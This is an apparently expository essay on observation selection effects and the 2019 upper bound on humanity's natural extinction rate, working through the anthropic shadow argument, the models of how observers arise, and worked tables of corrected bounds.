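# Observation selection effects in the 2019 upper bound on the natural rate of human extinction

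## The survival record and the anthropic shadow argument

Natural extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions. Nobody can measure it directly, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. Researchers can add up estimates for the separate hazards, but any such list omits hazards that nobody has thought of. The length of time humans have survived reflects every natural cause at once, including the unknown ones. But only a species that has survived can examine its own survival record. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when data can come only from cases where someone exists to collect them. Since 2005, several researchers have argued that this bias undermines conclusions drawn from a long and safe past.

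In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the length of time humanity has survived to set an upper limit on the yearly chance of natural extinction. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that humans have lived through some 2,000 centuries of natural hazards, and could hardly have done so if the risk were high.

The 2019 upper bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. It excludes nuclear weapons and human-caused climate change, which earlier humans never faced. If technology, a wider habitat and a larger population have made people safer from natural hazards, the bound still holds, because today's risk would be lower than the past risk it limits. Some risks are partly natural and partly human-made. Modern travel, for example, can spread a naturally emerging disease much further than was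 once possible, and the survival of scattered prehistoric bands is weak evidence about the danger this poses.

### The bound from survival alone

Let μ, the extinction rate, be the chance per year that natural causes end humanity, and suppose that it stays the same from year to year. Fossil evidence on how long species last fits this assumption fairly well. Humanity then gets through one year with probability 1 − μ, and through t years with probability (1 − μ)^t, which for small μ is almost exactly e^(−μt). With T for humanity's total lifespan,

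P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt).

This is the naive likelihood, L. It is naive in that it contains no correction for selection.

A high extinction rate would make 200,000 years of survival very improbable, so the upper bound depends on how low a survival probability we are willing to accept. The strictest threshold Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used was one in a million. Setting e^(−μt) = 10^−6 and taking natural logarithms gives μt = 13.8. Dividing by 200,000 years gives an annual rate of μ = 6.9 × 10^−5, or roughly 1 in 14,000. At any higher rate, the probability of surviving to the present would have been less than one in a million. A looser threshold of one in ten requires only μt = 2.3, which lowers the bound to 1.2 × 10^−5, or 1 in 87,000 per year, but with less confidence.

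The upper bound also depends on when the record starts. The figure of 200,000 years rests on anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia, about 195,000 years old. A find in Morocco is about 315,000 years old, though its skull may be more primitive in form. If we assume that earlier human species faced much the same natural risks, the record can start earlier still, at the split from the Neanderthals or at the origin of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago. The bound falls in proportion to the length of the record, so using the whole genus lowers it to 1 in 870,000 per year at the one-in-ten standard.

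| Start of the record | Survival time (years) | Ceiling on μ at one in ten | At one in a hundred | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10^−5 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 6.9 × 10^−5 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 7.3 × 10^−6 | 1.5 × 10^−5 | 4.4 × 10^−5 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 3.9 × 10^−6 | 7.8 × 10^−6 | 2.4 × 10^−5 |
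| Origin of *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1.2 × 10^−6 | 2.3 × 10^−6 | 6.9 × 10^−6 |

A strictly constant rate is not essential. If the rate rose and fell, the same arithmetic bounds its average over the period.

These standards are relative likelihoods, which measure how well a given extinction rate predicts the evidence compared with a very low rate, here 10^−8 per year. At that low rate, humanity would have had a 99.8 per cent chance of lasting 200,000 years, so dividing another rate's likelihood by this figure barely changes it. A rate of 6.9 × 10^−5 per year has a relative likelihood of one in a million.

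The one-in-a-million figure is the probability of the survival record given a rate of 6.9 × 10^−5, not the probability that this is the true rate. Getting the second from the first takes a prior, which is a view of how probable each rate was before considering the record. If someone initially thought the high rate a billion times more probable than the low one, the record would cut those odds by a factor of a million, and the high rate would still be favoured at a thousand to one. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) likewise argues that a strong enough prior for high rates could outweigh the 2019 figures. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues express "near certainty" that the yearly risk is below 1 in 14,000, they are assuming that nobody has so lopsided a prior. That assumption seems fair, but it doesn't come from the survival record.

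*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the possible causes, still cites the 1 in 870,000 bound, but includes a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that it ignores how old hazards might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) argues that natural risk may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. His objection concerns whether the past resembles the present, whereas the worry about selection effects would arise even if nothing had changed in 200,000 years.

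### Guaranteed survival

Thomas rejects the selection argument but illustrates its appeal well with an example. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and catches only fish longer than six inches. She can learn little from her catch about how many small fish the pond holds, because the net could not have caught any. Similarly, no one can find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing.

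The version that started the present debate came from particle physics. Some people feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, might create a black hole or a "strangelet" (a lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into its own kind), or might tip empty space into a lower energy state. The last of these, vacuum decay, would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A natural reply is that the Earth has survived billions of years of violent collisions produced by cosmic rays.

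Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that this reply gives a false sense of security. Suppose that vacuum decay typically sterilises a cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years. The chance that a given planet escapes for 4 billion years is then e^(−400,000), but any observers must be on a planet that escaped. As Tegmark and Bostrom state explicitly in the shorter version published in *Nature*, if intelligent observers need at least 4.6 billion years to arise, they will find that they have a long safe past however frequent the sterilisations are. For an observer, the probability of finding such a past is therefore 1 whether catastrophes are rare or common, so finding one does not favour either hypothesis.

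Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence about the rate that our own survival does not guarantee. The other planets in the solar system are intact, which is reassuring about black holes and strangelets, because Earth could have survived the destruction of a planet such as Neptune. This evidence does not help with vacuum decay, which would destroy us as soon as we could observe it.

Because observer selection could bias the survival record, they limited the rate of vacuum decay using the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilisation were frequent, few regions would stay safe for long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by e^(−t/τ), where t is the formation date and τ the typical time between catastrophes. The unknown time that observers take to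 evolve after their planet forms contributes only a separate factor, which cancels. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, the chance that an observer's planet formed as late as the Earth would be less than one in a thousand. This gave a limit of about one sterilising catastrophe per billion years.

### The toy model and its factor of 5.5

Vacuum decay would kill everyone, but most natural disasters might not. An eruption or impact may leave survivors who can later find the ash or the crater. The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković first published a simple model of such disasters in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) brought the model to a wider readership.

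The model has a single possible catastrophe in a given past period. P is the chance that it happens, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. The worked example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran supervolcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago, with P = 0.5 per million years and Q = 0.1.

Take a thousand histories of a million years each. In 500 of them there is no eruption, and people are around at the end. In the other 500 the volcano erupts and people survive in only 50. That leaves 550 histories with anyone in them, of which 50 contain an eruption, a share of 1/11. Yet an eruption happened in half of all the histories. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer with "we exist now" as the evidence:

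P(eruption | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

Ćirković and colleagues divide the true chance by this second figure and call the result the overconfidence parameter. Here it is 0.5 ÷ (1/11) = 5.5. They interpret it as the factor by which people who trust their own history underestimate the danger, but Thomas disputes this.

In general the factor equals (1 − P + PQ)/Q. It rises quickly as the eruption becomes deadlier. With P still at 0.5, the factor is 50.5 if the chance of survival is 1 in 100, and 500.5 if it is 1 in 1,000. As Q approaches zero, the numerator approaches 1 − P and the denominator approaches zero, so the factor grows without limit. The factor is also larger for rarer events. At Q = 0.1, lowering P from 0.5 to 0.01 raises it from 5.5 to about 9.9. Ćirković and colleagues wrote that for events that would certainly extinguish humanity, "we should have no confidence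 in historically based probability estimates".

They also sketched a version with N occasions for disaster, each with probability α of a disaster that is lethal with probability β. Observers survive all N occasions with probability (1 − αβ)^N, so surviving worlds are disproportionately those where disasters are rare or mild. They expected simulations to show that this bias is strong.

### Hazards in the shadow

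Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the past catastrophes that no observers could find in their own history. The term now also refers to the resulting underestimate of risk. A catastrophe's date matters as well as its size, because life has time to recover and produce observers after a huge impact early in the Earth's history, but not after a very recent one. On a chart of severity against time, the shadow therefore covers the corner where events are both severe and recent.

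They plotted crater size against age using the Earth Impact Database, a catalogue of known craters, and found an empty corner where large, young craters would be. The one clear outlier is Chicxulub, the crater from the impact of 65 million years ago. They point out that nobody could find the trace of a 100-kilometre object that struck within the last million years, so its absence does not show that such objects are scarce. They offer the plot only as a possible illustration and concede that many of the ages are poorly known. The plot is weak support in any case, because the corner would also be empty if large impacts were rare.

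By their criteria, the shadow lowers estimates for any hazard that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, is still quite uncertain, and has a frequency inferred mainly from traces on Earth. Their list includes impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and extreme solar flares, though the bias affects some more than others. Astronomers can count stellar explosions in other galaxies, which would not have prevented humans from existing to observe them. Asteroid estimates now depend more on telescope surveys than on craters. The estimate for a collision with a passing black hole is hardly biased, since it comes from knowledge of the Sun's neighbourhood.

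Supervolcanoes were the best terrestrial case in "Anthropic Shadow," which cited the idea that Toba had cut humanity to around 1,000 people. That would make it a near miss of the kind the model describes. More recent evidence makes a near-extinction at Toba unlikely, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. This weakens the example but does not change the arithmetic.

Vacuum decay was the extreme case, with Q = 0. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues rejected this inference as offering no reassurance, and found the same error in a 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider.

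### From counting disasters to measuring survival

The toy model is about how often events such as great eruptions occur in the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues base their bound on the length of the survival record, not on counts of eruptions or craters, so multiplying the bound by 5.5 would not correct it.

The worry applies to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues for a different reason. They bound the rate of extinction itself, which no one survives, so their problem is at the Q = 0 end of the model, where the overconfidence factor is infinite. Every species that examines its own past will find that it has not gone extinct, but one that did so after 2,000 years would have a record of only 2,000 years, which would rule out very little. A long record is guaranteed only if observers are also slow to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the term observerhood for the step at which a species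 becomes able to study its own survival record, for instance by dating fossils, and write S for the time it takes. Language, writing and science might all have to come first. They compare this to a case in which human evolution needed 10 million years without an asteroid impact. Any human would then find 10 million years without an impact in the past, whatever the true rate of impacts.

Suppose nine million species like our own each have an extinction rate of 8 × 10^−5, somewhat above the strictest ceiling, and each needs 200,000 years to produce observers. On average, one of them would survive that long. Its scientists would date their oldest fossils, apply the naive likelihood and wrongly conclude with near certainty that their extinction rate is below 6.9 × 10^−5. The extinction of the other species would be evidence against that conclusion, but those species left nobody to report it.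 Scientists of a far safer species, with a rate of 10^−8, would find a record of the same length when they reached the same stage, so neither group could tell from that length whether its extinction rate was high or low.

If that is humanity's position, 200,000 years of survival may reflect either a low extinction rate or luck, and the ceilings in the table are too low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues raised this objection to their own bound and answered it with an adjusted likelihood that takes as given that humanity lasted long enough to produce observers.

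## The 2019 correction and why it moves the bound so little

In the example of the nine million species, every species needed exactly 200,000 years to produce observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model that time, S, as random, so a species can produce observers early or late. The size of the correction depends on how probable the early times are.

Under the paper's definition, an observer need not be conscious or biological. A machine estimating a rate would need the same correction if its ability to make the estimate depended on that rate. The paper also assumes that the time a species would take to develop science (S) is independent of when an asteroid or an eruption would kill it (T).

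### The adjusted likelihood

The naive likelihood is the share of all lineages that would last beyond t at a given extinction rate. The adjusted likelihood is the same share among only those lineages that last long enough to produce observers:

L* = P(T > t, given that T > S).

To calculate it, take each possible lifespan s in turn. Multiply the probability density of extinction at that age, μe^(−μs), by the chance that observers have appeared by then, written F_S(s). Adding up the results for every lifespan longer than t gives the chance that a lineage both outlasts t and produces observers. Adding them up for all lifespans gives the chance that it produces observers at all, and L* is the first sum divided by the second:

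L* = ∫ₜ^∞ μe^(−μs) F_S(s) ds ÷ ∫₀^∞ μe^(−μs) F_S(s) ds.

A long-lived lineage has more time to produce observers, so the lineages that produce them are longer-lived than average. L* is therefore never smaller than the naive likelihood, and the correction can only loosen the bound. The correction also takes the arrival of observers as given and does not use it as evidence, which Thomas thinks is a mistake.

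### Three accounts of how observers arise

Everything now turns on F_S. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try several forms, each matching a different view of human evolution.

Model 1 has a single chance step, which has the same probability θ of happening each year. The chance that it has happened by time t is F_S(t) = 1 − e^(−θt), and the expected wait is 1/θ years. The step could represent a lucky mutation that started language. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014) argues for such a sudden origin. It reduces human syntax to one operation, "merge", which joins two items into a set and can then work on its own output. For example, merge can join "the" and "apples" into one unit, then join that unit with "ate". The oldest undisputed symbolic objects, pierced shell beads, are about 100,000 years old, roughly half the age of the first anatomically modern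 humans. From this and other evidence, Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues infer that language arose in "a single, rapid, emergent event".

De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) challenged the single-mutation version in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*. They calculated how probable such a mutation would be in a population of at most about 15,000. It would have spread easily once it appeared, but a mutation with so large an effect is very unlikely to appear. They found it more probable that a moderate number of mutations accumulated, each with a moderate effect. Sudden and gradual accounts of syntax both still have defenders, according to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*.

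Model 2 also has one step, but its yearly probability rises with time. The formula is F_S(t) = 1 − e^(−(θt)^k), where k is greater than 1 and a larger k means a steeper rise. The rise represents growing or denser populations speeding up cultural evolution. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell and colleagues, 2009), which reports a simulation of 100 small groups over 100 generations. Learners usually end up a little less skilled than the people they copy, but occasionally one ends up more skilled. With more contact between groups, learners have more people to copy, and the occasional gains outweigh the losses. When one half of the simulated world was ten times as densely settled as the other, the denser half remained more skilled throughout.

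The same simulation allows skills to decay where people are few, which a rate that only rises leaves out. Model 2 is also slightly at odds with the independence of S and T. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count a large population among the traits that protect a species from extinction, so a sparse population might be both slow to produce observers and easy to wipe out.

Model 3 has k steps that must happen in order, each at rate θ, and represents a more piecemeal development of tools, culture and language. It is the natural choice for anyone persuaded by de Boer and colleagues. It also fits the archaeological view, described in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, that the components of modern behaviour built up gradually in Africa instead of arriving in one late revolution.

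When k = 1, Models 2 and 3 both reduce to Model 1. As k grows without limit, both can approach a fourth model, in which observers appear only after a fixed time.

### Model 1 in full

Model 1 is simple enough to solve by hand. Extinction and observerhood are in a race, one at rate μ and the other at rate θ, and the chance that observerhood comes first is its share of the combined rate, θ/(θ + μ). Putting this and F_S into the general formula gives

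L* = ((θ + μ)/θ) e^(−μt) − (μ/θ) e^(−(μ+θ)t).

The expression is easier to read when rearranged:

L* = e^(−μt) × [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))].

The first factor is the naive likelihood and the bracket is the correction. If observers tend to arrive quickly, θ is large, the bracket is close to 1 and the survival record can be taken at face value. As θ falls, the quantity (1 − e^(−θt))/θ rises towards t but never exceeds it, so the bracket can never exceed 1 + μt. In the limit, as θ goes to zero,

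L* = e^(−μt)(1 + μt).

This is the largest correction Model 1 allows. This limit holds however improbable observers are, even if they would be expected to take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

To find the corrected bound at the strictest standard, set L* equal to 10^−6 and take logarithms, which gives

μt = 13.82 + ln(1 + μt).

Without its last term, the equation μt = 13.82 + ln(1 + μt) is the naive calculation. Substituting 13.82 for μt on the right-hand side gives 16.51, substituting 16.51 gives 16.68, and further substitutions converge on 16.69. Dividing by 200,000 years gives μ = 8.3 × 10^−5, or about 1 in 12,000 per year, compared with the uncorrected 6.9 × 10^−5. At the one-in-ten standard, the equation becomes μt = 2.30 + ln(1 + μt), and its solution is 3.89. The correction raises that bound from 1.2 × 10^−5 (1 in 87,000) to 1.9 × 10^−5 (about 1 in 51,000) per year.

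In the worst case, the strict bound rises by a factor of about 1.2 and the loose one by about 1.7. The correction enters only through a logarithm, which grows slowly. It adds 2.87 to an uncorrected value of 13.82 in the strict case and 1.59 to one of 2.30 in the loose case, so the strict bound moves proportionally less.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give results for two intermediate cases:

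| Expected wait for observers | Ceiling on μ at one in ten | At one in a hundred | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.2 × 10^−5 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 6.9 × 10^−5 |
| 20,000 years | 1.3 × 10^−5 | 2.5 × 10^−5 | 7.3 × 10^−5 |
| 200,000 years | 1.7 × 10^−5 | 3.1 × 10^−5 | 8.1 × 10^−5 |
| No upper limit (θ → 0) | 1.9 × 10^−5 | 3.3 × 10^−5 | 8.3 × 10^−5 |

The published table labels the two middle rows θ = 2 × 10^−4 and 2 × 10^−5, which would mean waits of 5,000 and 50,000 years. Recalculation shows that their figures fit θ = 5 × 10^−5 and 5 × 10^−6, which mean the waits given here, 20,000 and 200,000 years. The error does not affect the worst case. It remains uncorrected because *Author Correction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) changed only the acknowledgements.

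The correction changes the likelihoods much more than the bounds. At a rate of 6.9 × 10^−5, the bracket can reach 14.8, so the correction can raise the relative likelihood from one in a million to about fifteen in a million. That difference should matter to anyone who began with a strong belief in high extinction rates. The bound barely changes because e^(−μt) falls so steeply at this point that a slightly higher rate brings the likelihood back down to one in a million.

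Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the worst case as a change of less than a factor of 2. This holds for all three standards in the table but not for every possible standard. If a relative likelihood of one in two were enough to exclude a rate, the correction would raise the ceiling by a factor of 2.4, though few people would want to exclude a rate on such weak evidence.

In the limiting case, the bound shifts by the same factor whatever the length of the record, because t enters the equation only through μt. If the wait for observers began with the genus *Homo*, the bound from the whole genus therefore also loosens by a factor of 1.7, from 1 in 870,000 to roughly 1 in 510,000 per year.

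### Lucky lineages are early ones

The correction stays small even when observers are extremely rare. This may seem odd, because if observers typically take a billion years to appear, one might expect any species that has them to be very old, whatever its extinction rate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer with an example. Suppose that the extinction rate μ is 10^−3 per year, so that a typical lineage lasts 1,000 years, and that the rate θ at which observers arise is 10^−6 per year, so that they would take a million years on average to appear if the lineage never died out. About one lineage in a thousand produces observers before it goes extinct. In nearly all of these, the improbable step happened early, since the chance of a lineage surviving for a million years is e^(−1,000). The average wait among the successful lineages is 1/(μ + θ), or about 1,000 years, so their scientists would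 typically find a record of around 1,000 years and would have no reason to think their species safe.

The same thing happens in Models 2 and 3. With two steps, or with a rising rate and k = 2, the expected wait without extinction is again around a million years or more. Yet at an extinction rate of 10^−3, observers typically appear after about 2,000 years.

This changes the conclusion about the nine million species, each with an extinction rate of 8 × 10^−5. Suppose they produce observers by chance at a rate of one in a million per year, instead of all needing 200,000 years. One species in 81, or about 111,000 in all, produces observers, after an average of some 12,000 years. The expected number of these species that last 200,000 years is only about 0.2. A few scientists might still, by bad luck, find a long record despite a high extinction rate, but scientists in over a hundred thousand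 other species would find much shorter ones. A 200,000-year record is therefore strong evidence of a low extinction rate, even after allowing for the fact that only observers can find it.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, found the same effect in a model of the whole history of life. They supposed that intelligence requires six evolutionary steps, each with an expected wait a thousand times the habitable lifetime of the Earth, and considered only histories in which all six happen in time. In one version, a catastrophe could send life back to the start if the third step was not yet complete. When catastrophes were frequent, the first three steps happened in quick succession, because a catastrophe would probably have reset life during any long gap between them. The last three steps, which were safe from such resets, were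 spread evenly over the remaining time.

If a threat can strike in any year, observers are more likely to find that the improbable steps in their history came quickly. A distant deadline, such as the brightening of the Sun, does not have this effect. Natural extinction at a constant rate can strike in any year, so a high rate leaves observers with short records.

### Several slow steps

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated Models 2 and 3 numerically and reported that the bias grows with k. Letting θ go to zero, as before, gives the exact worst-case bias.

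When steps are very slow, the chance that all k of them have happened by time t is proportional to t^k. The physicist Brandon Carter's model of the evolution of intelligence, which Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, put into Bayesian form, has a similar power law. Model 2 follows the same law when its rate is low, so for whole-number k the two models share a limit. Substituting s^k for F_S(s) in the general formula gives

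L* = e^(−μt) × [1 + μt + (μt)²/2! + … + (μt)^k/k!].

This is the probability of at most k events in a Poisson distribution with mean μt, the standard distribution for the number of random, independent events in a fixed period. With k = 0 it is the naive likelihood, the chance that no extinction event has occurred, and with k = 1 it is the limit of Model 1. The adjusted likelihood for k steps is what the naive likelihood would be if a lineage could survive k otherwise fatal events and died at the next.

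Solving the formula for 200,000 years gives these ceilings:

| Slow steps (k) | Ceiling on μ at one in ten | Increase over the naive bound | Ceiling on μ at one in a million | Increase over the naive bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10^−5 | none | 6.9 × 10^−5 | none |
| 1 | 1.9 × 10^−5 | 1.7 times | 8.3 × 10^−5 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10^−5 | 2.3 times | 9.6 × 10^−5 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^−5 | 2.9 times | 1.07 × 10^−4 | 1.5 times |

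The factor-of-2 limit applies only to Model 1. At the one-in-ten standard, two slow steps are enough to exceed it, and three raise the bound from 1 in 87,000 per year to about 1 in 30,000. The near-certain bound changes less, from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 9,400. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues read their plots for k = 3 as showing that rates above 10^−4 have zero likelihood. The exact likelihood at 10^−4 is about three in a million, which would look like zero on a plot but is just above their strictest threshold.

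For a handful of steps, the correction weakens the 2019 bound by a factor of two or three at most. But that maximum rises with each added step, because each one makes early observers rarer relative to late ones.

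## When the correction fails: observers who can only arrive late

If we keep adding steps and make each one quicker, the random variation in the waiting times averages out, and observers arrive at a nearly fixed time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat this limit as a fourth model, in which every lineage that reaches a fixed age τ produces observers, and none does so earlier. The model could represent a slow, deterministic build-up of traits.

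The adjusted likelihood is easy to derive here. A lineage produces observers exactly when it survives to τ, which has probability e^(−μτ). It survives to the present age t with probability e^(−μt). Dividing the second by the first gives

L* = e^(−μt) ÷ e^(−μτ) = e^(−μ(t−τ)).

Only the years after τ provide evidence about μ, because every observer's species must have survived the earlier ones. If τ is 190,000 years, a 200,000-year record constrains μ no more than a 10,000-year record would without the selection effect. An extinction rate of 10^−4 per year then has an adjusted likelihood of 37 per cent. If τ equals t, L* is 1 for every rate, and the record carries no information about μ.

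| Fixed wait for observers (years) | Years that still count | Ceiling on μ at one in ten | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10^−5 | 6.9 × 10^−5 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 1.4 × 10^−4 |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 2.3 × 10^−4 | 1.4 × 10^−3 |
| 195,000 | 5,000 | 4.6 × 10^−4 | 2.8 × 10^−3 |

Under this model, our actual situation would be worse than the one in the bottom row. People have been able to study humanity's survival record for a few centuries at most, so a fixed timetable would put τ almost at the present.

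### How many steps it takes

As k grows, Models 2 and 3 both approach the fixed-time model, but for different reasons. In Model 2, when k is large, the term (θt)^k is tiny while θt is below 1 and enormous once it is above 1, so the chance that observers have appeared jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 around t = 1/θ. In Model 3, the total wait for k steps has a mean of k/θ and a standard deviation of √k/θ, so the standard deviation falls from 100% of the mean with one step to 25% with sixteen.

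To find how large k must be to cause serious problems, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed an extinction rate at their strict upper bound, 6.9 × 10^−5, and asked under what conditions a typical observer would find a 200,000-year record. They set θ at 10^−7, so each step in Model 3 would take ten million years on average. Model 2 then requires k = 14, which puts the expected arrival of observers at 203,000 years. The chance that they arrive within 10,000 years is 3.4 × 10^−14, and the chance that they arrive within 100,000 years is about 1 per cent. For Model 3 they give k = 16, with an expected arrival at 190,000 years and a less than 0.02 per cent chance of arrival within 100,000 years.

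The Model 3 figures are wrong. Among lineages that produce observers before dying out, the wait for observers follows a Gamma distribution with shape k and rate μ + θ. For k = 16, the mean wait is about 232,000 years, and the chance that observers arrive within 100,000 years is 0.2 per cent. Fourteen steps would have been enough in this model too. The error makes little difference to the argument, since the chance of arrival within 10,000 years is still far below one in a trillion.

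All these percentages describe only the lucky lineages that produce observers despite a high extinction rate. The bias also doesn't require steps as slow as ten million years. Suppose sixteen steps average 12,500 years each, so that observers take an average of 200,000 years to appear, give or take 50,000. An extinction rate of 6.9 × 10^−5 per year then has an adjusted likelihood of about 1 in 75, compared with a naive likelihood of one in a million.

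### The charge of overconfidence

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that such models are too sure that observers must come late. They imagine an annual extinction rate of 10^−4 and a fixed wait of 200,000 years before observers can appear. The chance of surviving that long would be e^−20, or about 1 in 485 million (the paper has 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humans survived through such unlikely luck should also allow that they could have developed science early through similar luck. Language, writing and science may be very unlikely to develop within 10,000 years, but they think it "exceptionally overconfident" to put the odds below 1 in 200 million.

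A simple variant of their model shows how much this reply achieves. Suppose that observers appear after 10,000 years with probability ε, and otherwise only after 200,000 years. The same division as before gives

L* = 1 ÷ (1 − ε + εe^(190,000μ)).

Solving for μ gives these ceilings:

| Chance of early observers (ε) | Ceiling on μ at one in ten | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.4 × 10^−5 | 8.5 × 10^−5 |
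| 1 in 100 | 3.6 × 10^−5 | 9.7 × 10^−5 |
| 1 in a million | 8.4 × 10^−5 | 1.5 × 10^−4 |
| 1 in 200 million | 1.1 × 10^−4 | 1.7 × 10^−4 |

The reply protects the strict bound well. Even if observers had only a 1 in 200 million chance of arising early, the bound would rise by a factor of about 2.5, to 1 in 5,800 per year. At high extinction rates, so few lineages survive 200,000 years that even a very small number of early observers would outnumber the observers who arrive late.

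The looser bound is more fragile. At its uncorrected ceiling of 1 in 87,000 (1.2 × 10^−5), one lineage in ten still survives 200,000 years, so rare early observers make little difference. Someone who gives early observers a 1 in 100 chance, which is not an overconfident estimate, must raise that ceiling threefold, to about 1 in 28,000.

The upper bounds also depend heavily on how early observers could have appeared. If the earliest possible date were 100,000 years into the human record instead of 10,000, every upper bound in the table would almost double. Archaeology has some bearing on whether observers could have appeared halfway through the record.

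### Could science have come sooner?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to the uneven spread of modern human behaviour, such as making symbolic art, ornaments and geometric blades. This behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but parts of Africa have evidence of artwork and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago. Since some communities made the change more than 100,000 years before others, they argue that a much faster path to science cannot be ruled out.

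Later work supports the view that modern behaviour emerged unevenly. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and found neither a threshold at which a complete package of modern behaviour appears nor a steady build-up across the continent. Innovations came and went at different times in different places, with long periods of no change. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* gives examples: shell beads became more common in Morocco and Algeria 100,000 to 95,000 years ago, while elaborate bone tools appear at Katanda, in the Congo, about 88,000 years ago. Neither work discusses extinction rates. But if the path to modern behaviour depended this much on local history, a fixed timetable for the whole species looks unlikely, which counts in favour of the 2019 correction.

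The same evidence also contains some support for late observers. Scerri and Will conclude that humans took many millennia to reach the critical mass for the "ratchet effect", in which people keep the improvements they inherit and add to them. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* infers from the date of the earliest known split among living human populations that people had the capacity for language by about 135,000 years ago. Science came more than 130,000 years later. Early art in Africa shows that one stage of this development could happen early, but it provides little evidence about farming, writing and science, which no community developed until much later. Neighbouring communities that shared ancestors and ideas are also weaker evidence than separate species would be.

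An outside cause may have kept people everywhere from farming earlier. At the coldest points of the ice age, carbon dioxide fell to about 180–200 parts per million, and *Uncooling the planet* argues that crops then grew so poorly that farming offered little advantage over foraging. The climate also swung rapidly until about 11,700 years ago, when the swings eased rather abruptly, according to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*. Farming arose on several continents soon after the ice age, and *The Ant and the Grasshopper* notes that many researchers have proposed climate change as the trigger.

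None of these works applies the point to extinction risk, but it could matter a good deal. If science needs farming, and farming was impossible until 11,700 years ago, the fixed-time formula leaves only the years since then as evidence, and the strict ceiling would rise to about 1 in 850 per year.

That is an extreme reading. The world was warm about 125,000 years ago, well after modern humans first appeared, so any climatic barrier had probably lifted once before. Suppose observers had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing then, 75,000 years into the record, and otherwise could not appear until the present. The two-date formula then gives upper bounds of about 1 in 18,000 per year at the one-in-ten standard and 1 in 6,800 at the strictest. These are much weaker than the published bounds, but much stronger than 1 in 850.

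Climate may not explain where farming began. *Through Time and Across Traits* proposes a rival hypothesis that farming should begin where people had run out of large prey, not simply where the climate had settled. Testing it requires places where those two changes did not happen together.

### Other species and past catastrophes

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their bound with data that human survival should bias much less, such as how long mammal species typically last. People could exist to study mammal fossils whether a typical species lasted 10,000 years or 10 million.

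The highest mammal figure they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 1.8 × 10^−6 per year for a single species, about a fortieth of the strict ceiling. Another fossil estimate is 0.4 per million species-years. Methods based on genetic family trees give 0.023 for mammals and 0.22 to 0.36 for primates, though critics dispute these methods. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) likewise concluded that the usual benchmark of one extinction per million species-years is substantially too high.

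Hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct close relatives, seem to have died out somewhat faster than typical mammals. The median hominin species spans about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. At the strict ceiling on the extinction rate, an average species would last only about 14,500 years.

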